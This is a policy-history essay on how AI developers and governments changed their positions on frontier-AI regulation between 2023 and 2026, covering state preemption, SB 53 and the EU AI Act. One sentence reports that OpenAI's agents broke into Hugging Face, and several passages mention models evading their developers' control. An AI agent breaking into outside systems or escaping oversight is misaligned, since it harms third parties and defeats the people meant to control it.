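In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, given to a subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Altman (2023) proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted companies to test models before release and publish the results. Axios (2023) reported that he told Senator Lindsey Graham a new agency should have the power to issue licences and take them away. Biden's order five months later was much weaker, since it only required reports.

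*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record, quotes Senator Dick Durbin as saying he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But the senators' fears did not all come from Altman. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs, and gave his worst fear only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that he had never said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

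Companies also disagreed with each other that day. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to make rules for particular uses of AI instead of "regulating the technology itself" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). She opposed a new agency.

Altman narrowed his proposal the following month in his written answers, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, which he expected to be more capable than those already "shown to be safe". Companies could presumably have kept selling their existing models without a licence. He was less welcoming towards the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were already drafting. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, though he soon withdrew the remark. TIME reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken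 the act.

In 2023, OpenAI therefore supported strict rules on future systems but resisted some rules on present ones. It later opposed particular bills, perhaps more because there were now bills to oppose than because its interests had changed.

### Why a developer would want federal preemption

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* explains that Congress gets this power from Article VI of the Constitution. A federal floor overrides weaker state rules but allows stricter ones, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter ones. Congress can also forbid states to act without making a rule of its own, which leaves companies with no rule.

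A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a Californian rule about training affects the product that people use in Texas. The strictest state can end up regulating the whole country. Having many legislatures also makes it more likely that at least one will pass a rule a company finds unacceptable. If each of the 50 states independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing such a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A company would much rather deal with Congress alone, even if Congress had a 20 per cent chance of passing the same rule.

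There is also a good public-interest argument for a single federal law. If every state sets its own deadline for reporting accidents and its own definition of a dangerous model, companies spend money on lawyers without making anyone safer. But Congress rarely passes laws on technology, so asking for a federal law to replace state laws can amount to asking for no law. It helps to look at what federal rule, if any, a company wants in place of the state ones.

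### SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that tested the developers' support for binding rules. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to comply led to serious harm. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone kill large numbers of people or attack critical infrastructure.

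OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was particularly concerned about the bill's effect on developers who release models for anyone to download, since they can't control how others use them. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

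Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave OpenAI, Google and Meta the result they wanted. His stated reason was different from theirs. He objected that the bill covered only large models, and a law that also covered small ones would have been broader. But governors don't usually say they gave in to an important local industry, and his veto message mentioned how many leading AI companies California has. He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later.

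### The requests of March 2025

In early 2025 Trump's officials invited comments on the AI Action Plan he had ordered. OpenAI complained about the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. It proposed that developers who voluntarily worked with federal testers be protected from state rules on frontier models. Google argued that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk.

| Organisation | Position on SB 1047, August 2024 | Main requests to the White House, March 2025 |
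|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Override state laws on frontier models; test models by voluntary agreement |
| Google | Opposed | Override state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed | Protect developers' freedom to release open models |
| Anthropic | Benefits probably outweighed costs, after amendments | Test models for national security risks; keep the safety institute; tighten controls on chip exports |
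| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed | Leave rules on building models to Washington; punish harmful uses |

Anthropic did not ask for an override. Since the developers disagreed, anyone who claims that governments followed them has to specify which ones. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found a wide range of attitudes to technology, which became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT.

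Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He now said it would be "disastrous" if companies needed government approval before releasing models, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). PBS reported that he could not imagine how to comply with "50 different sets of regulations" and wanted one "light touch" federal framework. The Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave executives who testified with him also favoured a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

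This is the clearest reversal by any developer, but it came more than three months after Trump revoked Biden's order and three months after Vance's speech in Paris. The government may have influenced the company rather than the other way round. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a commentary in thezvi, offers roughly that explanation, with the guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

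OpenAI's public language changed less than Altman's testimony. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website up to July 2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 384 times in 2023, 687 times in 2024 and 322 times in the first part of 2025, which was on course to pass the 2023 total. "Governance" fell from 33 mentions in 2023 to 18 in 2024 and 5 in the first part of 2025. The counts aren't adjusted for how much the company published, and "safe" can refer to children's accounts as well as to catastrophe. Still, they suggest that OpenAI kept writing about safety while governments were dropping the word, but wrote less about who should be in charge of safety.

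### The moratorium and the December order

Three days after Altman's second hearing, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put this moratorium in Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote on 22 May. The moratorium set no federal safety standard in return, and it went further than OpenAI's March request because it covered many kinds of automated decisions as well as frontier models.

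Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in June. He called it too blunt and asked for a national law that would make developers disclose how they test their models. Republican governors objected too. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children and musicians. She agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned it.

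On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because Cruz and others who had supported it voted to remove it once they had lost. The vote is also weak evidence of senators' views on frontier risk, since Blackburn's main objections concerned children and copyright. Even so, senators rejected something that much of the technology industry wanted. Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

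That December, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

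Trump's officials had openly supported preemption for some time. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership* describes a hearing in which Cruz got Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to back it. Kratsios also warned that foreign developers might otherwise build on an adversary's models and chips. His concern was competition with China, though an AI developer could have made the same argument.

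### Money in elections

Companies and investors began spending heavily on AI policy in the second half of 2025, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, launched that August with more than $100 million and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It supports a single national framework for AI, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI.

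Brad Carson, whose advocacy group had welcomed the decision to keep the American testing centre, helped found a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections through its own committees.

By these early figures, the side that wanted fewer state rules had several times as much money. But the committees formed at least six months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so their spending can't have caused the retreat. The spending may have affected what Congress did next, directly or by making candidates afraid of becoming targets.

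### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, federal rules would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

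According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyber-attack, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A Republican thus helped put loss of control back into a proposed American legal definition, 16 months after Trump revoked the order that first included it.

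OpenAI had published its own plan two days before, a day after Trump's order on testing frontier models, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. OpenAI wanted Congress to require developers to have their most capable models tested by the federal centre before release. But its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the centre only recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments", and would let a developer release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. The centre has a budget of $10 million and could well miss deadlines, though OpenAI also asked Congress to give it more money.

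OpenAI's plan and the draft overlapped heavily, but the draft was stricter on developers in one respect and more lenient in another. It required audits twice a year, while OpenAI wanted them yearly. OpenAI asked Congress to override only state laws on frontier safety, while the draft would also have overridden a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft was 269 pages long, too long to have been written in the two days after OpenAI released its plan, so any influence OpenAI had on it must have come earlier.

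Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, head of America's largest federation of trade unions, said she would applaud serious regulation but opposed restricting the states' power to act. Carson said that state legislators had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled.

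The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the one on frontier risk, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but doubted that either safety advocates or the large companies would be entirely happy with it. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, thought Congress could move fastest on disclosure and outside audits, because both developers and safety advocates supported them. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

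In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, not stricter ones. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would give developers much less of what they had wanted from preemption, because California could still set stricter rules.

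### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position changed quickly during the summer of 2026. On 15 July its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), warned states against "mission creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Within days the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August the company asked California to add rules to SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that wanting to prevent a catastrophe might be only part of the company's reason.

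On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) linked the call to the incidents with OpenAI's own agents and to concern that AI could speed up its own development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before its session ended. He also endorsed four Californian bills, including one to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks, although eight weeks earlier he had told states to leave technical reviews to Washington. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the "recent jump in capabilities".

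Lehane did not say in September whether the national rules should override state law. They probably would, since he presented the June plan as the way to get them, and in that plan OpenAI asked Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". This was a much smaller request than the ten-year moratorium, because Congress would first have to pass a strong federal law, and states could still make rules on children's safety, electricity and other subjects. In the meantime OpenAI wanted states to keep legislating, provided they copied one another. It calls this "reverse federalism", because the states would write the standard that Congress later adopts.

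### Did developers always want one national standard?

OpenAI can fairly say that it has long preferred national rules. Altman addressed his 2023 proposal to the federal government. In his written answers, he supported efforts to "harmonize" what different authorities expected of AI companies, though his examples were federal and international. OpenAI also argued for national rules when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, while Biden was still president. Altman did not ask to override state laws in his 2023 written testimony, but that means little, because few states had passed any that mattered to OpenAI.

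However, a consistent preference for federal over state regulation can't explain the changes in the standard itself. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. In 2025 he wanted light regulation, with no approval required before release. In June 2026 the company supported compulsory tests, but without power for the testers to block a release. In September it wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

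He might reply that in 2023 he wanted licences only for future models, and that two years later he was objecting to approval for every model. That reading is strained because a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, and OpenAI's models had become far more capable by then. The company's explanation for September 2026, that new capabilities changed its mind, is more convincing because the company admits that it changed its position. But the public learned about the Hugging Face attack that summer, so OpenAI also had its reputation to repair.

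### Which came first?

If governments followed the developers, requests should come before actions and roughly match them. The table sets out the main cases.

| Government action | Earlier request from developers | Did the action match? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Heads of three companies suggested it in May | Closely |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | OpenAI asked for licensing or registration in May | Weaker than the request |
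| Pledge to revoke Biden's order, December 2023 and July 2024 | No public request from a leading developer | No request to match |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | Yes, for different stated reasons |
| Paris summit and renamed institutes, February to June 2025 | No public request to drop "safety" | No request to match |
| Ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025 | OpenAI and Google wanted an override of state laws on frontier models | The House went further; the Senate refused |
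| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The same requests | In part, since it could not override state law |
| Permission to sell H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Nvidia lobbied for it; Anthropic had asked for tighter controls | Yes for the chip-maker, no for Anthropic |
| Order on testing frontier models, June 2026 | OpenAI published its plan a day later | The published plan came too late |

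This view fits the record best for 2023 and for state laws, but it fits the retreat itself badly. Trump first promised to revoke Biden's order about seven months after Altman had asked the Senate for rules stricter than the order's. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024, eight days after the Republican platform repeated the promise. They may have asked for the promise in private, but they are investors rather than developers, and most of the companies they fund were far below the order's reporting threshold.

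Vance and Sacks also suspected that companies asking for safety rules were protecting their own market position. They treated the developers' warnings as a reason for doubt, which officials who took their opinions from the developers would be unlikely to do.

The Senate's vote is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. Politicians can adopt an industry's beliefs about a danger and still refuse it a favour, particularly when governors and parents' groups are lobbying on the other side. But the vote does show that developers could not count on getting what they asked for, even from a Republican Congress.

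A government can do what an industry wants without being asked, because it is afraid of losing the industry's investment. Political scientists call this structural power. Britain's postponed law on AI developers is a plausible case, since ministers feared that American companies would invest elsewhere. Structural power helps the fifth view account for several blanks in the table, but it also makes it a version of the third view, in which officials put investment first without changing their minds about the danger.

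Officials are also less likely to have taken their beliefs from the developers in 2025 than in 2023, at least in Britain, where by 2025 ministers had their own testers and did not have to rely on what the developers told them.

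## What each view predicts, and why the retreat alone cannot decide

All five views predict that governments would stop talking about catastrophe, whether because officials lost interest, lost office, put competition first, decided that the alarm was a mistake or copied the developers. The retreat alone therefore cannot show which view is right.

### A worked example of weak evidence

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

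odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a historian thinks the attention view and the turnover view are equally likely before she learns what happened in 2024 and 2025. She gives the retreat a probability of 0.8 if the attention view is true and 0.7 if the turnover view is true, since the believers might have won their elections. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.14, so learning of the retreat moves her only from even odds to about 53 to 47 in favor of the attention view.

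The other three views barely change the result. Suppose she gives the retreat a probability of 0.8 on the competition view, 0.7 on the developer view and 0.6 on the correction view. If all five views start at 20 per cent, they end between about 17 and 22 per cent.

Trump's revocation, Vance's speech and the renaming of the American institute together give her little more evidence than one of them would, because all three followed from one election. The British renaming may have followed from it as well. Independent pieces of weak evidence do add up, but slowly. It would take 17 of them, each with a ratio of 1.14, to move even odds past nine to one.

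A published official estimate that lowered the risk would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the historian compares the correction view with the attention view, again at even odds. She puts the probability of such an estimate at 0.3 if the government had corrected an error and 0.02 if it had merely lost interest. Finding one would move the odds to about 94 to 6 in favour of the correction view, while failing to find one would move them to about 58 to 42 in favour of the attention view. The lack of any published correction counts against the correction view, but only modestly, because governments often revise their opinions in private.

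All these numbers are illustrative. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives step-by-step guidance on using such probabilities in case studies, but cautions that researchers cannot specify them unambiguously. Other scholars doubt that the method is worth the trouble, while *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends it. Here the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Even if the historian changed 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.6, the odds would move only to 60 to 40.

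Several of the views can also be true at once, in different proportions in each country, although the example assumes that only one is. In Washington, a change of president might explain most of the retreat and fear of China some of it. In London, the wish for investment might explain most of it and fading attention the rest. We may therefore learn little about the retreat in one country from evidence about the other.

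### What would tell the views apart

| Test | Attention | Turnover | Competition | Correction | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did attention fall first? | Yes, before official language changed or at the same time | Not necessarily; language changes when new leaders arrive | Not necessarily; language changes after news about rivals or investment | Not necessarily; language changes after new evidence about the risk | Not necessarily; language changes after developers change theirs |
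| Did continuing office-holders change their words? | Yes, most of them | No | Yes on regulation, less on the danger itself | Yes, and they could explain why | Yes, soon after the developers |
| Did money and legal duties survive? | Existing ones often do, through inertia; few new ones appear | Only those that the new leaders cannot or do not bother to cancel | Cheap testing does; costly duties do not | Both shrink | Those the developers accept do |
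| Did any official assessment lower the risk? | No, because nobody looked again | Perhaps, if the new leaders ordered one | No | Yes, at least in private | Perhaps, if developers had lowered theirs |
| Did policy track developers' requests? | Only by coincidence | Only where the new leaders already agreed | Often, where the request helped growth or the national lead | Only where the evidence supported the request | Yes, closely and soon afterwards |
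| What did officials do when evidence of danger returned? | Took up the subject as coverage grew, then dropped it again | Those who had never believed did little unless the new evidence persuaded them | Acted, but chose measures that would not cost them the lead | Raised their estimate in line with the evidence | Waited for the developers' warnings and repeated them |

Officials who stayed in office are the best test of the turnover view. Suppose the chance that Ursula von der Leyen would stop quoting the extinction statement while she kept her job was only 0.2 under the turnover view and 0.8 under the attention view. Her change of language would then shift even odds to 4 to 1 against the turnover view. That result would apply to the European Commission and have almost no bearing on Washington.

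Developers' requests are harder to use as evidence, because a government that wants investment will grant many of them whatever it thinks of the developers' judgement. Its response to requests that would slow growth is more informative. Even in 2023, when governments were listening most closely to developers' warnings, neither Biden nor Rishi Sunak introduced the licences Sam Altman had asked for.

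A return of official concern about danger is a useful test only if its possible causes occur separately. In 2023 the models improved, the press took an interest and the developers gave their warnings within a few months of each other, so any of the three could have caused officials' concern. It would be more informative if officials reacted to test results that the newspapers had ignored, or stayed calm during heavy coverage that contained no new evidence.

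Anyone who fills in this table in late 2026 already knows many of the outcomes and can easily fit the predictions to them. A defender of the attention view can attribute the survival of model testing to inertia. If ministers had closed the institutes, the same defender could have said they had lost interest, and a view that allows for both outcomes gains no support from either.

### Reading belief from speech

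Much of the evidence for these tests comes from speeches, in which officials choose their words for an audience. Von der Leyen spoke in Paris immediately after Vance. Fortune (2025) quotes her saying both that "safety is in the interest of business" and that "we have to cut red tape". Readers can cite the first remark as evidence of continuity or the second as evidence of a retreat, but neither shows how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

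The same caution applies to 2023. Sunak wanted foreign leaders to come to his summit, so he had something to gain from sounding worried, just as Peter Kyle did from sounding relaxed while courting investors in 2025. Taking one man's speeches at face value and dismissing the other's as politics is inconsistent without a separate reason.

Remarks are more credible when they don't suit the speaker's purpose. Two examples are Sunak's low estimate of the extreme risks, a week before his own summit, and Kyle's paragraph on loss of control. Together, they suggest much less change from Sunak to Kyle than the two ministers' headlines do.

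Unprepared remarks also deserve extra weight. *Bill Clinton's operational code* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2000) compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous comments as measures of his basic beliefs about politics, and concluded that the spontaneous comments were preferable, particularly for picking up personal dispositions. By that standard, Vance's interview with Ross Douthat is better evidence of Vance's beliefs than his speech in Paris, though he still knew the public would hear the interview.

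Public speech can be a fair guide to a leader's general outlook. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's private conversations, and his outlook in them was about as hostile as in his speeches, although more complex. But a leader's hostility shows in everything he says about his enemies, whereas an estimate of one unlikely danger might come up in a single meeting and never appear in a speech.

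### Treating a government as one mind

Asking what "Britain" or "Washington" believed also wrongly treats a government as if it had one mind. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) observed that most analysts explain a state's action by looking for a goal that would make it reasonable. He thought this useful for many purposes, but said it hides the fact that the maker of policy is "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors".

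He compared it to watching a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. At first the viewer assumes that one player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might instead suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or there might be several players with different aims who bargain over every move, so the side sometimes loses a knight only to make one player's rook more important.

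In February 2025 the British government took "safety" out of its institute's name, issued a press release about growth, and warned Parliament about losing control of AI. If we treat the government as a single actor, we have to find one belief that explains all three. If organisations were following routines, the testers kept testing and the press office promoted growth, as it did with most announcements. If officials were bargaining, Kyle may have wanted to please Washington while his scientists wanted to protect their work on loss of control. Each got something, and the combined result need not match what anyone believed.

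A group's estimate of risk can change greatly without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose five officials put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 20, 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000. The middle estimate is 1 in 50. The two most worried officials then leave, and two people who think the chance is 1 in 5,000 replace them. The middle estimate is now 1 in 5,000, a hundred times lower. An outsider who saw only the group's decisions might conclude that it had examined the evidence and corrected an error.

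The answers in the table therefore need to be about particular people and agencies. Biden's Commerce Department may have been more worried than his White House, and the British institute's staff may have been more worried than their ministers.

### Records of private belief

Four kinds of record could show what officials thought in private. Minutes show what they argued to each other, though their colleagues were an audience too. Briefings show what staff told a minister, but not whether she agreed. Intelligence assessments are the most likely place to find an estimate of the risk and the reasons for any change in it. Memoirs give an official's own account, written with hindsight and a reputation to protect.

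Historians have used such papers to check public statements. *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000) compares the beliefs about Vietnam that Johnson expressed in public with those his advisers expressed in private. Most of the equivalent papers on AI are still closed.

British departments must send the records they select for preservation to The National Archives within 20 years, according to the archive. Papers on the Bletchley summit are therefore due by 2043 and those on the renaming by 2045. Most records are open on arrival, but some stay closed because releasing them could damage national security or international relations, which could easily apply to assessments of AI weapons risks. A department can also ask to keep a record longer, usually for up to ten years at a time. A public inquiry could bring papers out much sooner.

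American presidential papers should open earlier. The public can request Biden's from 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years after leaving office, or until 2037 for Biden. These include confidential advice between a president and his advisers, according to the US National Archives' *Presidential Records*, which a historian of this subject would most want to read. Classified papers can stay closed for longer. The current administration's records open to requests five years after it ends, according to the Trump Library's *Submit a FOIA Request*, which will be in 2034 if Trump serves a full term.

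That assumes the records survive and the law still applies. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which makes these papers public property, is unconstitutional. The White House promised to keep preserving records, but Jason Baron, a former National Archives official, warned that millions of them might never become public (The Spokesman-Review, *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*). In May a federal judge ordered most White House offices, including the National Security Council, to comply with the act, but his order did not cover Trump or Vance (IBTimes UK, *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?*). Appeal judges heard the case on 16 October and pressed the administration's lawyer hard (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

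Politicians often publish memoirs within a few years of leaving office, though there is no set timetable. Requests for specific documents can be quicker. In Britain, people can ask a department for information as soon as it exists, subject to the same kinds of exemption.

In May 2025 von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year", as The National (2025) reports. More than 70 scientists asked her that November to retract the claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says that documents the Commission released on request, after a lengthy process, showed that the claim came from statements by Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. This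 supports the developer view for the Commission in 2025, although the claim was about what AI could do, not how dangerous it was.

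## Which laws and official commitments outlasted the change of language

Officials' private papers on AI will stay closed for years, but laws are public and take more effort to make or undo than speeches. During the retreat, the European Union began applying legal duties to the most powerful models, and three American states then passed their own laws. Most of the AI rules that governments dropped or delayed in the same period had little to do with catastrophic risk.

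Voluntary promises lasted less well than laws because they can end without anyone deciding to end them. In February 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to protect elections from AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the pledge expired that December and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are also voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. A law stays in force until someone repeals it, so it is more likely than a promise to survive when officials lose interest.

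### Europe's duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning frontier models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so the European rule covers more models.

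Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models and the machines they run on from hackers. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

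"Systemic risk" broadly covers large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a developer could satisfy much of Article 55 without considering catastrophe. The code of practice, drafted by independent experts including Yoshua Bengio and published by the Commission in July 2025, is more specific. Under its safety and security chapter, developers agree to assess four risks every time: loss of control, cyber-attack, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agree to decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds the limit.

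Companies covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and those that refuse have to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The four risks include everything that the ministers in Seoul described in May 2024 and that the signatories in Paris left out.

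### What Europe withdrew or postponed

The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission abandoned in February 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of governments and the European Parliament agreeing on the proposal. Kraus points out that France had questioned it well before Trump's election. The directive could have made frontier developers more careful by giving them more to fear from lawsuits, although catastrophe was not its subject.

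The second change came through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The deadline moved back 16 months, to December 2027, for systems used in sensitive decisions such as hiring, lending and policing, and 12 months, to August 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU legislators used the same package to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material, so they were willing to add rules where they saw a clear abuse.

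They could also have postponed the frontier duties, and they had been asked to slow down. Sweden's prime minister wanted a pause in applying the act, and Trump's officials lobbied against it. There are several likely reasons why the frontier duties survived:

- **They had already begun.** Companies were complying with them before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, while the high-risk duties lay in the future.
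- **Developers had instructions.** The Commission defended the high-risk delay partly on the ground that technical standards were not ready. For frontier models, the code of practice filled that gap.
- **They bound few companies.** The high-risk rules reach banks, hospitals and employers all over Europe. The frontier rules reach a handful of developers, most of them American, so relaxing them would have done little for European business.

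A fourth possible reason is that European officials believed in the danger. The first three reasons are enough to explain the outcome, but they don't rule this one out.

Mistral, the French developer, is the exception to the third reason. In late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models. Only 18 months earlier, France had itself proposed extending the AI Act to such models. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister, warned that the act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. The French government turned against these rules while official alarm was at its height, which fits the view that it put competition first better than the view that its concern faded with public attention.

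### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

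California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. The federal draft of June 2026 later set the same threshold. SB 53 lists a model that evades its developer's control among the possible causes.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it will recognise and reduce these risks. Before releasing a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the dangers from models it uses internally. These assessments matter because a model could escape control inside the company before customers see it. Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger without fear of punishment.

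California thus made much of what companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty. But each company still writes its own framework. The state can fine a company that pledges not to release a model above some threshold and then breaks that pledge. The company can also withdraw the pledge by amending its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version, summarised in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), went further than California's law by prohibiting the release of models that posed a risk of critical harm. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes with legislators, who passed them in March 2026. The changes removed the prohibition, and most of the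 new text closely follows California's law.

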